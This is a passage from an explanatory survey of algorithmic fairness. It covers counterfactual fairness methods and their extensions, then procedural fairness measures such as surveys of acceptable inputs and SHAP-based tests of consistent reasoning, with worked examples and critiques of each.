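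Ceragioli and Primiero's own method is a formal system for checking proofs of counterfactual fairness. It runs the classifier again on only the features that the protected attribute does not affect, so it does not need to calculate the new income. In their example, the protected attribute is marital status, and the check leaves out income and work experience because both depend on it. The chance of a loan is 60 percent in both runs, so the classifier passes. The method requires less causal knowledge than a full set of equations, but it needs a classifier that still works when some inputs are missing.

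Abduction doesn't always produce a single value, which is why the definition uses probabilities. Suppose that U is the sum of lasting ability, with a standard deviation of 8 marks, and luck on the day, with a standard deviation of 6. An applicant who scored 5 marks above the group average may have high ability or may have been lucky. If ability and luck both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the applicant's ability is 3.2 marks above average, with a standard deviation of 4.8.

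### How dropping race can create unfairness

Fairness through unawareness fails when other inputs act as proxies. Kusner and colleagues give an example in which removing race from the inputs makes a fair prediction unfair. A car insurer wants to predict accidents, Y. Drivers differ in aggressiveness, an unobserved factor U, and more aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race are more likely to prefer red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The causal graph is A → X ← U → Y, where A is race and X is the preference for red cars.

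Take the simplest equations, X = A + U and Y = U, with A equal to 1 for half the drivers and 0 for the rest, and let U have a variance of 1. An insurer that leaves out race and fits a straight line to X alone finds a slope of

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

The premium is then 0.8(A + U) plus a constant. Members of the group pay 0.8 more than equally aggressive drivers of other races, because the insurer mistakes their taste in cars for aggression. If the insurer includes race, the same method gives a prediction of X − A, which equals U. Subtracting A removes the part of the preference for red cars that is due to race, so changing a driver's race changes X and A by the same amount and leaves the premium the same.

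This correction works only because race has no effect on accidents in the example. Kusner and colleagues also consider a university that predicts success after graduation, where discrimination against women directly reduces their success. Ordinary regression on all the data then predicts lower success for women. These predictions are accurate but not counterfactually fair. The same problem arises in the crime example, since race affects where people live and their neighbourhood affects their chance of arrest. An organisation therefore needs to know which causal graph applies before it can say whether including race would help.

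### Using only what the attribute did not cause

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that are not descendants of the protected attribute A.

The proof applies the three steps to any person and any variable W that is not a descendant of A. Abduction uses only the person's actual record, so it gives the same background factors whichever value A is later set to. Action changes only the equation for A. Prediction then computes W from its own equation, its parents' equations, and so on back to the background factors. None of these equations contains A, because if one did, a chain of arrows would lead from A to W. W therefore has the same value whether A is a or a′. The same holds for any number of such variables, and so for any function of them.

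The cutoff on U is fair because the background variables U are never descendants of A. Excluding A and its descendants is sufficient for counterfactual fairness but not necessary. The insurance premium X − A uses both race and a descendant of race, and it is fair because their effects cancel.

The result has the odd consequence that a predictor could apparently use the mother's race without violating the rule, because a child's race does not cause the mother's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that the list of protected attributes would be at fault, since it should normally include the causes of any attribute already on it.

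The training method draws many possible values of U for each person in the training data, in proportion to how well each value fits the person's record. A learning algorithm then fits the outcome Y using only these values and the non-descendants of A. The prediction for a new applicant is the model's average output over that applicant's possible values of U.

### Three levels of assumption

Such a predictor can use more of a person's record if its designer assumes more. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions.

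- Level 1 uses only observed features that are not descendants of the protected attribute. The designer needs to know which features the attribute affects, but needs no equations. For race and sex, few if any useful features are likely to qualify.
- Level 2 adds unobserved causes, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the observed features with some randomness. The designer estimates these causes from the record and predicts from the estimates.
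- Level 3 assumes that the equations determine every feature exactly once the background factors are known. In the common additive form, each feature equals a function of its parents plus an error term. The designer calculates the error term by subtraction and uses it as an input.

In the example of ability and luck, a Level 2 predictor would use the estimate of ability, 3.2, and a Level 3 predictor would use all 5 marks. Level 3 keeps more information, but it assumes that the group has no influence on anything left after subtracting the group average. Kusner and colleagues call the untestable parts of such models conjectures, which designers should revise when new data contradict them.

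### Predicting first-year grades at law school

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey recorded each student's race, sex, score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA) and average grade in the first year. In their example, a school wants to predict a student's first-year average without bias from race or sex. Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex affect all three academic results, so Level 1 leaves no variables to use for the prediction.

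For Level 2, they assumed that a hidden variable, knowledge, influences GPA, LSAT and the first-year grade, and is independent of race and sex. They estimated each student's knowledge from the data and predicted the grade from that estimate alone. For Level 3, they used race and sex to predict GPA and LSAT, then predicted the first-year grade from the differences between each student's actual and predicted results. They fitted the models on 80 percent of the students and measured the error on the rest.

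| Predictor | Inputs | Prediction error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| All features | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, Level 3 | GPA and LSAT after subtracting the part that race and sex predict | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' error is 5 to 6 percent higher than that of the predictor that uses all features, and 3 to 4 percent higher than that of the unaware predictor. The increase seems modest, although the recorded grades are a questionable standard for measuring it. If race and sex bias the first-year grades, as Kusner and colleagues believe, part of the increase arises because the fair predictors do not reproduce that bias.

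To test the two ordinary predictors for fairness, they assumed the Level 2 model was true. They used it to generate students' results with their actual race and sex and again with a different race or sex, then compared the predicted grades. The predictions that used all features shifted noticeably when race changed. The unaware predictor's predictions shifted less, but it also failed the test. Changing sex made little difference to either, because in the fitted model sex had only a weak effect on GPA and almost none on LSAT.

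The test could not reveal a mistake in the model. If knowledge as Kusner and colleagues define it is not independent of race, the Level 2 predictor could be unfair and still pass. They defend the procedure by arguing that researchers usually assess causal methods in simulations where the assumptions hold, to see how well the methods work with limited data. That aim is reasonable for a first experiment, but the test does not show whether the predictor would treat real applicants fairly.

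Their other case study shows how much can depend on a hidden variable. They modelled 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. Officers arrested 12.1 percent of the white men and 19.8 percent of the Black Hispanic men. In the model, race and a single hidden factor called "criminality" influence whether officers frisk, search or arrest a man or use force on him, and race has no influence on criminality. Under these assumptions, one can estimate how many arrests officers would have made if every man had been white. Kusner and colleagues say they do not claim a solid theoretical basis for the model.

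### Why equal average effects are not enough

An easier requirement would drop the individual counterfactuals and compare averages:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a′)).

The notation do(A = a) means intervening to set A to a for everyone. The two sides are the shares of people who would get the favourable decision if everyone had belonged to one group and if everyone had belonged to the other. An experiment could in principle estimate both, for example by randomly assigning names to job applications to change the race that employers perceive.

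Averages can hide discrimination against individuals. Suppose the university admits applicants from group 0 if U is above zero and applicants from group 1 if U is below zero. It would admit half of all applicants if everyone were in group 0 and half if everyone were in group 1, so the average effect of group is zero. But every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Kusner and colleagues argue that society should not settle for a guarantee that permits this. One could object that individual effects probably don't cancel out this way in real decisions, but that is a claim about what would have happened to particular people, so it relies on the counterfactuals that the averages were supposed to avoid.

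The two approaches can also disagree in the other direction. If a researcher compares applicants from the two groups who have the same score, the cutoff on U appears to discriminate, since at a score of 65 it admits only those from group 0. Kusner and colleagues reply that this compares different people. At that score, an applicant from group 0 has U = 5 and one from group 1 has U = −5.

### Using the whole record

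Later researchers have mostly tried to recover the accuracy that Kusner and colleagues gave up. *Counterfactually Fair Representation* (Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, 2023) lets the predictor use features that the protected attribute affects, after averaging each person's real record with a computed counterfactual one. The applicant who scored 65, and would have scored 75 in the other group, gets an average of 70. Had the applicant been in group 1, the real score would have been 75 and the counterfactual score 65, so the average would still be 70. Any predictor that uses only such averages and U is counterfactually fair.

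In experiments on the Adult income dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, an ordinary model was right 81.4 percent of the time, a predictor restricted to non-descendants of sex 76.0 percent, and the averaging method 79.5 percent. When Zuo and colleagues changed a person's sex, the ordinary model's predicted probability moved by 0.234 on average, and the averaging method's by 0.013. The results were weaker on the law school data, where the average change fell from 0.135 to 0.066 with one causal model and from 0.134 to 0.108 with another.

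Under the theorem, the change should be exactly zero, so the remaining change presumably comes from errors in the neural networks that estimated U and the counterfactual records. These errors probably also explain the gain in accuracy. In an exact causal model, U determines both versions of the record, so their average adds no information beyond U. But an estimate of U loses some of the information in the record, and the average can restore it.

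Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, average the predictions instead of the records. Let φ be the most accurate ordinary predictor, which may be unfair, and let x′ be the record the person would have had with the other value a′ of the protected attribute. They prove that the most accurate fair predictor is

P(A = a) · φ(x, a) + P(A = a′) · φ(x′, a′).

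The proof assumes that U is independent of the protected attribute and that one can recover U exactly from a person's record.

At the invented university, the most accurate prediction is that everyone who scores 65 or more will finish. An applicant from group 0 who scored 60 would have scored 70 in group 1. The prediction is 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, so the fair prediction is 0.5. Everyone with U between −5 and 5, about 38 percent of applicants, also gets 0.5, because their group membership determines whether they finish.

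Zhou and colleagues also calculate the smallest possible loss of accuracy, assuming the causal model is right. For squared error, it is the variance of A multiplied by the average squared difference that the protected attribute makes to the expected outcome of people with the same U. At the university this is 0.25 × 0.38, or about 0.1, compared with an error of zero for the unfair predictor. The loss is zero when the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, as in the red-car example.

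Zhou and colleagues also give a limit on the unfairness that errors in the counterfactual records can cause. If each estimated record is within ε of the true one, and φ changes by at most L per unit of change in the record, then the predictions for a person and their counterfactual differ by at most Lε on average. Measuring this difference requires true counterfactuals, which no real dataset contains, so they trained a generator on the law school data to produce artificial students with known counterfactuals. One version of their method had a lower error and a smaller difference between the two predictions than both Kusner and colleagues' predictor and the method of averaging records.

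*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to correct a finished model's predictions without retraining it, which is useful when a company has bought the model from someone else. The correction uses each person's rank among people in the same group. Suppose a student's predicted grade is higher than those of 80 percent of students in the same group with the same underlying ability. The method replaces that prediction with the average, weighted by group size, of the predicted grades at the 80 percent mark in every group at that level of ability.

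This method treats chance differently from the earlier ones. If a noisy neighbour disturbed a student's homework, Kusner and colleagues' Level 3 calculation would keep the neighbour in the counterfactual. Generali Lince and colleagues instead draw new random disturbances, so only the student's ability stays the same. They prove that the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of people used for the correction, so halving the unfairness takes about eight times as many people. The proof assumes that a formula for calculating a student's ability from the record is already available.

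### Replacing the hand-made causal model

Most of these methods still need someone to supply a causal model, and whether a decision counts as fair depends on that model's details. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority predicts fraud from income. Income, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. A local man with an income of 0.9 would have earned 0.7 as an immigrant. If the coefficient were 0.4 instead of 0.2, he would have earned 0.5, and a fraud model that treated him fairly with the first coefficient might not with the second.

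Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 causal graphs. Valério and colleagues use an algorithm to find many graphs that fit the data and what the user already knows, then check a model's fairness under each. In a test on artificial data, the graphs agreed much more closely once the researchers specified that the other features could not cause the protected attribute. When they ruled out any effect of the attribute on one feature, the graphs agreed less closely, but the model's scores hardly varied between graphs and the estimated discrimination fell. A stable result can therefore come from the user's assumptions as well as from the data.

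*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) reduces the number of possible graphs by grouping variables into clusters and working out only how the clusters affect one another. However, it aims for fairness under interventions, which does not guarantee fairness for each individual.

Neural networks can also learn the causal effects. In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023) train networks to generate the features that a person would have had with a different protected attribute, then penalise the predictor for relying on the difference. The user still has to say which features the attribute affects. *FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement, so the user only has to say which column of a new dataset is the protected attribute. The researchers generated about 1.5 million artificial causal models and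 produced two versions of the outcome from each, one with the influence of the protected attribute and one without it. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict the unbiased outcome from the biased data.

On the law school data, FairPFN's predictions for a student and the student's counterfactual never differed by more than 0.05. On the Adult dataset, the largest difference was 0.2. Robertson and colleagues had to assume a causal graph for each dataset to calculate these differences, even though FairPFN no longer needs one to make predictions. FairPFN handles only one protected attribute, which must have two values, and its training assumes that nothing else in the data causes that attribute. On the law school data, it reduced the influence of race, but its predictions became more closely correlated with sex.

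There are no equations for how a photograph would change if the person's sex were different. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of faces, and asked human annotators to reject bad edits. The annotators kept 374 of the 1,352 edited images. One training method, which penalises different predictions for the two versions of a face, reduced the share of predictions that changed with sex from 10.3 to 2.5 percent on one collection. Accuracy fell from 95.5 to 94.1 percent, and the gap in error rates between men and women grew slightly.

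*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to generate counterfactual records. The model receives a person's record and rewrites it as if the protected attribute were different. The prompt limits changes to features with a plausible causal link to the attribute and instructs the model to avoid stereotypes. The researchers then run the predictor on the real and rewritten records to locate the layers where the attribute influences the result. When the predictor is in use, they adjust its activations at those layers to cancel the influence, without retraining it.

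Anderson and colleagues report that this improves counterfactual fairness on several prediction tasks. They acknowledge that its success depends on the causal assumptions behind the rewritten records. In the law school study, anyone could read the equations and object that knowledge is not independent of race. The assumptions in Llama's rewrites about how sex or race affects a medical record are not written down, so a critic has to infer them from the records it produces.

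## Procedural fairness: acceptable inputs and consistent reasoning

Procedural fairness concerns how the decision-maker reached a decision. Individual and counterfactual fairness instead test a decision rule by comparing the decisions it produces for two similar people or for two versions of the same person. Procedural fairness comes from psychology, where researchers have studied it since the 1970s.

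### Judging a procedure apart from its result

In their 1975 book *Procedural Justice*, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker examined how people react to different ways of settling legal disputes. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), who review this work in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, report that people judge an institution by its process as well as by what they get from it, and accept an unfavourable decision more readily if they think the process was fair. Later studies found the same pattern in legal, medical and economic settings.

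The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure by six rules. The procedure should treat people consistently, keep out the decision-maker's own bias, use accurate information, provide a way to correct mistakes, represent the concerns of those it affects, and meet ordinary ethical standards. Machine learning researchers have built measures for two of these rules, consistency between people and the ethics of using particular information. They have studied correction and representation mostly by asking users how fair a system seems.

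Most of the psychological findings concern whether people feel fairly treated, and a defendant can feel fairly treated by a biased court. Philosophers have asked when a procedure makes its result fair. John Rawls described cases of pure procedural justice, in which there is no independent standard for the right outcome, so whatever a fair procedure produces is just. One example is a lottery between two equally good applicants for the last university place. Bail decisions do have an independent standard, because some defendants will reoffend and others won't, so a scrupulous procedure can still detain the wrong people.

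### Inputs that people accept

Fairness through unawareness forbids one input, the protected attribute, and permits all the others. *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2016) proposed asking people which inputs they think are fair to use. People may object to an input for many reasons besides discrimination, for example because it invades privacy or is outside a person's control.

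Let U be the set of respondents and U_f the respondents who consider feature f fair to use. A model that uses the set of features F then has the score

process fairness(F) = |⋂_{f∈F} U_f| / |U|.

The numerator is the number of respondents who accept every feature in F, so anyone who objects to even one feature is not counted. Suppose ten people answer a survey about predicting reoffending. Respondents 1 to 9 accept the number of previous offences as a feature, respondents 1 to 8 accept the current charge, and respondents 1, 2, 3 and 10 accept age.

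| Inputs | Respondents who accept all of them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 10 | 1.0 |
| Previous offences | 1 to 9 | 0.9 |
| Previous offences, charge | 1 to 8 | 0.8 |
| Previous offences, charge, age | 1 to 3 | 0.3 |

Adding a feature can never raise the score, because it can only remove people from the list. Respondent 10 accepts the use of age but is already off the list for rejecting the use of previous offences.

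In a larger study two years later, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018) proved that adding a feature loses no more respondents, and often fewer, when the set already contains others. In the example, adding age loses six respondents when the set contains only previous offences, and five when it also contains charge. The respondents lost are those who accept every feature already in the set but reject the new one, and a larger set leaves fewer such people.

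This property is convenient for algorithms that search for good sets of features, but it also gives developers less reason to leave out unpopular inputs once they have included one. If only a fifth of respondents accept race, a developer who has already included it can add any number of other unpopular inputs, and the score will fall by at most another 20 percentage points. A model with several hundred inputs would probably score close to zero whatever they were, because almost every respondent would object to at least one.

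The basic score uses people's opinions before they know what effect a feature has. Two variants take effects into account. For features that make predictions more accurate, the first variant replaces U_f with the respondents who would accept the feature if it had this effect. For features that increase the disparity between groups, the second replaces U_f with those who would accept the feature even if it had this effect. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ask respondents only for the moral judgment and use the data to check whether each effect occurs, because people tend to be bad at predicting how an input will affect decisions.

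### What American crowd workers accepted

The 2016 study used records that the news organisation ProPublica had gathered about defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had been assessed by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 100 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, about nine possible inputs. For the last column, the workers had to suppose that the input made black people more likely than white people to be rated high risk.

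| Input | Fair to use | Fair if it raises accuracy | Fair even if it raises racial disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of previous offences | 95% | 93% | 83% |
| Description of the charge | 86% | 92% | 71% |
| Degree of the charge | 85% | 91% | 69% |
| Juvenile felonies | 74% | 80% | 61% |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | 65% | 71% | 53% |
| Other juvenile offences | 63% | 69% | 52% |
| Age | 44% | 61% | 32% |
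| Gender | 26% | 55% | 24% |
| Race | 21% | 42% | 17% |

The workers did not sharply distinguish protected attributes from other inputs. About a third rejected the use of minor juvenile offences, which are not normally a legally protected attribute, and the share who accepted the use of race doubled if it made predictions more accurate.

The sample of workers was a poor match for the defendants whose records the study used. Black people made up 51 percent of the defendants but only 3 of the 100 workers. The researchers acknowledge that the workers might not represent the population.

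The 2018 study collected 200 workers' judgments on each feature and added a second task, predicting whether someone stopped by New York police was carrying an illegal weapon. For this task, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used 30 features from police records of 2011 stops. Workers were most willing to accept features directly related to a crime, such as suspicion of a violent offence. They were less willing to accept "acting furtively", and least willing to accept features such as sex and race.

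The researchers deliberately left the word "fair" undefined. Very conservative workers rated the features as fairer than very liberal workers did, and when a feature increased disparity, its support fell much more among the very liberal workers. A model's score therefore depends on who takes the survey, and choosing the respondents is itself a political question.

### The cost in accuracy

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues trained a classifier on each of the 512 possible sets of nine features, including the empty set. They used logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. They reported three notable cases in their 2016 paper.

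| Classifier | Accuracy | Share of workers who accept every input |
|---|---|---|
| No inputs | 55.6% | 100% |
| Number of previous offences only | 63.0% | 95% |
| Most accurate of the 512 | 68.1% | 12% |

With only the one widely accepted input, the classifier achieves about 60 percent of the possible improvement over having no inputs. Much of the rest depends on age, which predicts reoffending well but which most workers considered unfair to use. A court would have to decide whether another five correct predictions per hundred defendants justify using a set of inputs when seven in eight respondents would reject at least one of them.

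A developer can turn this choice into an optimisation problem by setting the largest unfairness t that is tolerable and solving

maximise accuracy(F), subject to 1 − process fairness(F) ≤ t.

Thirty features give more than a billion possible sets, too many to try each one. The 2018 study used a fast approximate method and found that it came close to the best answer in the cases small enough to check. As t rose, the best set could lose features as well as gain them. At t = 0.55 on the COMPAS data, the method dropped several popular features so that it could include age.

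The 2018 study also measured how far error rates differed between white and non-white people:

outcome unfairness = |FPR_w − FPR_nw| + |FNR_w − FNR_nw|.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives wrongly predicted to be positive, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of actual positives wrongly predicted to be negative. In both datasets, classifiers with high process fairness had similar error rates for the two groups. But some classifiers with similar error rates used inputs that most workers rejected.

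Grgić-Hlača and colleagues attribute the similar error rates in these datasets to the features people accepted, which happened to carry little information about race. They do not expect acceptable inputs to produce similar error rates in general. At the invented university, most people would probably accept the test score as an input, but a single cutoff admits a smaller share of group 0's capable applicants than of group 1's.

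Another objection is that the score depends only on which inputs a model has, not on how it uses them. A university that admitted everyone with an even-numbered test mark would get the same score as one that admitted the applicants with the highest marks. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* makes this objection in general terms and adds that surveys are expensive to repeat for every new task. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, warn that respondents may be prejudiced and may change their minds later.

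### Similar people, similar reasons

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* proposes examining how a model uses its inputs. It requires that similar people from different groups go through similar decision processes. Write Φ(x) for the process that leads to the decision about person x. For a person x in one group and x′ in the other, the requirement is

distance between Φ(x) and Φ(x′) ≈ 0, whenever the distance between x and x′ ≈ 0.

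Consistent reasoning resembles individual fairness, except that it compares reasons instead of decisions. The difference matters when a model reaches the same decision for different reasons. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two loan applicants who have identical records but belong to different groups. The lender's model approves both, so comparing decisions would show no difference, but the model penalises one applicant more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income.

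The researchers represent the process with feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to one prediction. Their main method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for fairly dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP adds a person's inputs one at a time in every possible order and scores each input by the average change it makes to the prediction.

Suppose the invented university rates applicants by doubling their test score and adding 10 points if they belong to group 1. The average test score is 65, and half of the applicants belong to each group. For an applicant who scores 65, the test contributes 0 because the score is average. Group membership contributes −5 for an applicant from group 0 and +5 for one from group 1. The process is inconsistent because two applicants with the same test score have different attributions.

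The test has four steps.

1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and match each with the most similar person in the other group. Then do the same starting from the second group, which gives 100 pairs.
2. Calculate the attributions for everyone in the pairs, which gives two sets of 100 lists of numbers.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets are, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions and not just averages.
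4. Shuffle the group labels many times and record how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the real ones. This proportion, the p-value, is the model's score. A score of 0.05 or less counts as unfair.

To check the test, the researchers trained small neural networks on one artificial dataset and eight real ones. For each dataset, they built one model they considered fair, which used only inputs weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and one they considered unfair. On some datasets, including Adult, ordinary training produced the unfair model.

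| Model | Score (higher is fairer) | Gap in rates of positive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, fair inputs only | 0.943 | 0.079 |
| Adult, ordinary training | 0.012 | 0.180 |
| COMPAS, fair inputs only | 1.000 | 0.182 |
| COMPAS, ordinary training | 0.619 | 0.239 |
| COMPAS, made unfair on purpose | 0.001 | 0.367 |
| German credit, fair inputs only | 0.525 | 0.047 |

The ordinary COMPAS model used race as an input, and the rate at which it predicted reoffending differed by 24 percentage points between African Americans and others. Yet, to the researchers' surprise, matched defendants from the two groups had similar attributions. The researchers present this as a counterexample to the survey-based definition, because a model can use an unacceptable input without reasoning differently about the two groups. But the survey-based definition concerns whether an input is acceptable, which is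 a separate question from whether the model reasons consistently. Most of the crowd workers thought it unfair to use race at all, and they might still object to a model that gave it little weight.

The method can also test each input separately to find the source of an inconsistency. On the Adult data, it flagged sex in every run, along with relationship, an obvious proxy for sex because its values include "husband" and "wife". Removing the flagged inputs and retraining made the models' reasoning much more consistent and reduced average accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Reducing the influence of the flagged inputs in the existing model, without retraining it from scratch, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

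### Choices inside the test

The test needs a similarity metric to match people, just as individual fairness does. The researchers use Euclidean (straight-line) distance after rescaling every input to the same spread, which gives each input equal importance whether or not it matters for the decision. They also convert categories to numbers, so an occupation that happens to be number 1 counts as closer to number 2 than to number 12, and a different numbering could produce different pairs.

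The choice of "fair" inputs is also open to question. The researchers accepted an input if its correlation with the protected attribute was below 0.10, or below 0.20 for COMPAS and a dataset of law students, where most correlations were higher. But weak proxies are more predictive in combination. If the groups are equal in size, ten inputs that each have a correlation of 0.10 with group membership, and are otherwise independent, together let someone guess a person's group correctly about 62 percent of the time. The correlation also doesn't measure whether an input is relevant or intrusive.

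The choice of unfair models is partly circular. The researchers confirmed that a model was unfair by checking that its SHAP attributions for the protected attribute favoured one group, then showed that a score calculated from SHAP attributions was low. This confirms that the score detects unfairness that SHAP reveals, but it does not show how the score would respond to unfairness that SHAP misses.

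The most serious problem is the use of a p-value as a degree of fairness. A p-value depends on the sample size as well as on how large the difference is. When the researchers varied the number of pairs from 10 to 500, the test became reliable at recognising unfair models only as the number grew. A company could therefore make an unfair model more likely to pass by testing fewer pairs.

High scores are also hard to interpret. If the two sets of attributions were independent samples from the same distribution, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. The fair models score close to 1 partly because each person has a close match in the other set, which makes the two sets more alike than a random split of the same people would be.

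This would also explain why the fair model scored only 0.525 on the German credit data. The researchers looked for 100 pairs among the 200 people they had set aside for testing, out of 1,000 in the dataset, and many of the pairs were therefore not very similar. When they searched all 1,000 people with the same model, the average distance within a pair fell from 2.77 to 2.33 and the score rose to 0.708. They recommend searching at least 1,000 people and suggest generating artificial matches for smaller datasets.

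The score seems useful for ranking versions of a model on the same data with the same number of pairs. In one experiment, the score fell steadily as the researchers increased the weight of the protected attribute in a logistic regression in 50 small steps.

Bian and You point out that the result depends on the attribution method. They found that scores from SHAP and two faster methods were almost perfectly correlated, but they tested only logistic regressions, which are simple enough that one would expect the methods to agree. In Popoola and Sheppard's work, the choice of method changed the result. They compared how stable explanations were for two groups when they slightly altered people's records. On data about reoffending, SHAP alone showed no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.96), while the average of SHAP and another method, LIME, showed a clear one (p = 0.002).

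Some newer measures avoid the matching problem by comparing each record with an edited copy of itself. *Explanation Difference*, which Popoola and Sheppard describe in their survey, changes the protected attribute and adds up the resulting changes in the attributions. This needs no similarity metric, but it leaves income and every other feature unchanged, so it has the same weakness as editing a record to test counterfactual fairness.

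### When consistent reasoning leaves outcomes unequal

In 2025 the same team published a method for making a model's reasoning consistent during training. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* matches every person in the training data with the most similar person in the other group, and minimises

prediction error + α × average of |e − e′|.

Here e and e′ are the attributions for the two people in a pair, |e − e′| is the sum of the differences over all inputs, and α sets the weight given to consistency. SHAP is too slow to run at every step of training, so the method uses the gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if an input changed slightly.

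| Dataset | Consistency score, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Gap in positive predictions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.013 → 0.747 | 85.1% → 84.0% | 0.180 → 0.154 |
| Law school | 0.422 → 0.808 | 89.9% → 89.5% | 0.201 → 0.063 |
| COMPAS | 0.619 → 0.982 | 68.1% → 68.3% | 0.239 → 0.261 |
| Average of seven datasets | 0.158 → 0.917 | 84.4% → 83.5% | 0.191 → 0.122 |

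Consistent reasoning usually narrowed the gap between groups, but on COMPAS the gap widened slightly. A rule that treats similar records alike will still produce different rates if the groups' records differ. For example, if heavier policing led to more recorded arrests in one group, even a perfectly consistent rule would reproduce that difference in its results.

The researchers tried to separate the two sources of unequal outcomes. They first removed information about the protected attribute from the data and trained consistent models, which left gaps of at most 5 percentage points. Such small gaps were almost inevitable, because the models had almost no information left to tell the groups apart. They then assigned people to two groups by coin toss and trained models to reason differently about each group. Although the groups had no real differences, their rates of positive predictions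 differed by 21 to 47 points.

The effects of the data and the reasoning add up when both favour the same group, and can cancel when they favour opposite groups. Common methods for achieving statistical parity turned out to work through this cancellation. In models trained with three such methods, the gap in outcomes shrank but the consistency score was near zero. On the COMPAS and law school data, reasoning that had been fairly consistent became inconsistent. The attributions for the protected attribute now favoured the disadvantaged group.

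Popoola and Sheppard report a similar conflict in one of their own methods. On COMPAS, penalizing only unequal outcomes made the explanations for different groups 14 percent less consistent, while penalizing both kinds of unfairness made them 24 percent more consistent.

The invented university must likewise choose between a single cutoff, which treats applicants with equal scores alike, and statistical parity, which requires cutoffs 10 marks apart.

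The researchers regard a process that favours the disadvantaged group as unfair, and prefer to correct the data and keep the reasoning consistent. Someone who believes that worse schools cost group 0 those 10 marks could reply that the different cutoffs are the consistent ones. Those cutoffs treat similar applicants alike if similarity means being equally far above or below one's group average, and they satisfy counterfactual fairness in the causal model from the previous section. Whether a process is consistent therefore depends on which people count as similar, which Euclidean distance between raw records cannot determine.

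### Explanation, voice and appeal

Both measures test a model's general rule, so neither would catch a mistake in one person's file. If a clerk enters a test score of 75 as 57, the university still uses an accepted input and treats the applicant like everyone else with a 57. The applicant is the person most likely to notice the error, but can get it fixed only if the university discloses the score it used and lets applicants dispute it. This is why Leventhal's list included a way to correct mistakes.

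Min Kyung Lee and colleagues studied such safeguards in a 2019 laboratory experiment, *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's standards of fairness did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing how people's preferences led to the result had mixed effects, and made it seem less fair to some participants. Letting the group adjust the division together made it seem fairer. However, rejected loan applicants usually have far less control over the result than these participants had.

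Later experiments tested whether an opportunity to appeal makes decisions seem fairer, with conflicting results. In a 2023 study of loan decisions, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues found that people considered the procedure fairer when they could contest the decision. Explanations improved people's opinion of the information they received, but human oversight had no detectable effect. In a 2020 study of social media moderation, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found that none of their appeal designs made decisions seem fairer than having no appeal. Their participants often objected to the rules or to the use of automation, and an appeal against a single decision doesn't address either objection.

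These experiments all measured perceptions of fairness, which can improve while the decisions stay the same. Popoola and Sheppard cite research in which students considered simplified explanations, presented as decision trees, fairer than explanations of complex models, even though the underlying decisions were equally biased. A lender could use simplified explanations to reduce complaints without approving more loans.

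An accurate explanation can also be of little use to the person who receives it. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of telling a rejected applicant to increase their income by $15,000, which only some applicants could do. The advice can also go out of date if the lender changes its model before the applicant earns more.

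## Who decides which people are similar and which inputs are acceptable

Individual fairness and the test for consistent reasoning both require someone to choose a similarity metric, and surveys about acceptable inputs require someone to choose the respondents. At the invented university, these choices determine who gets a place.

### Two metrics for the same applicants

Take three applicants. Nina, from group 0, scored 65, which is 5 marks above her group's average. Otto, from group 1, scored 75, also 5 marks above his group's average. Paul, also from group 1, scored 65, 5 marks below that group's average.

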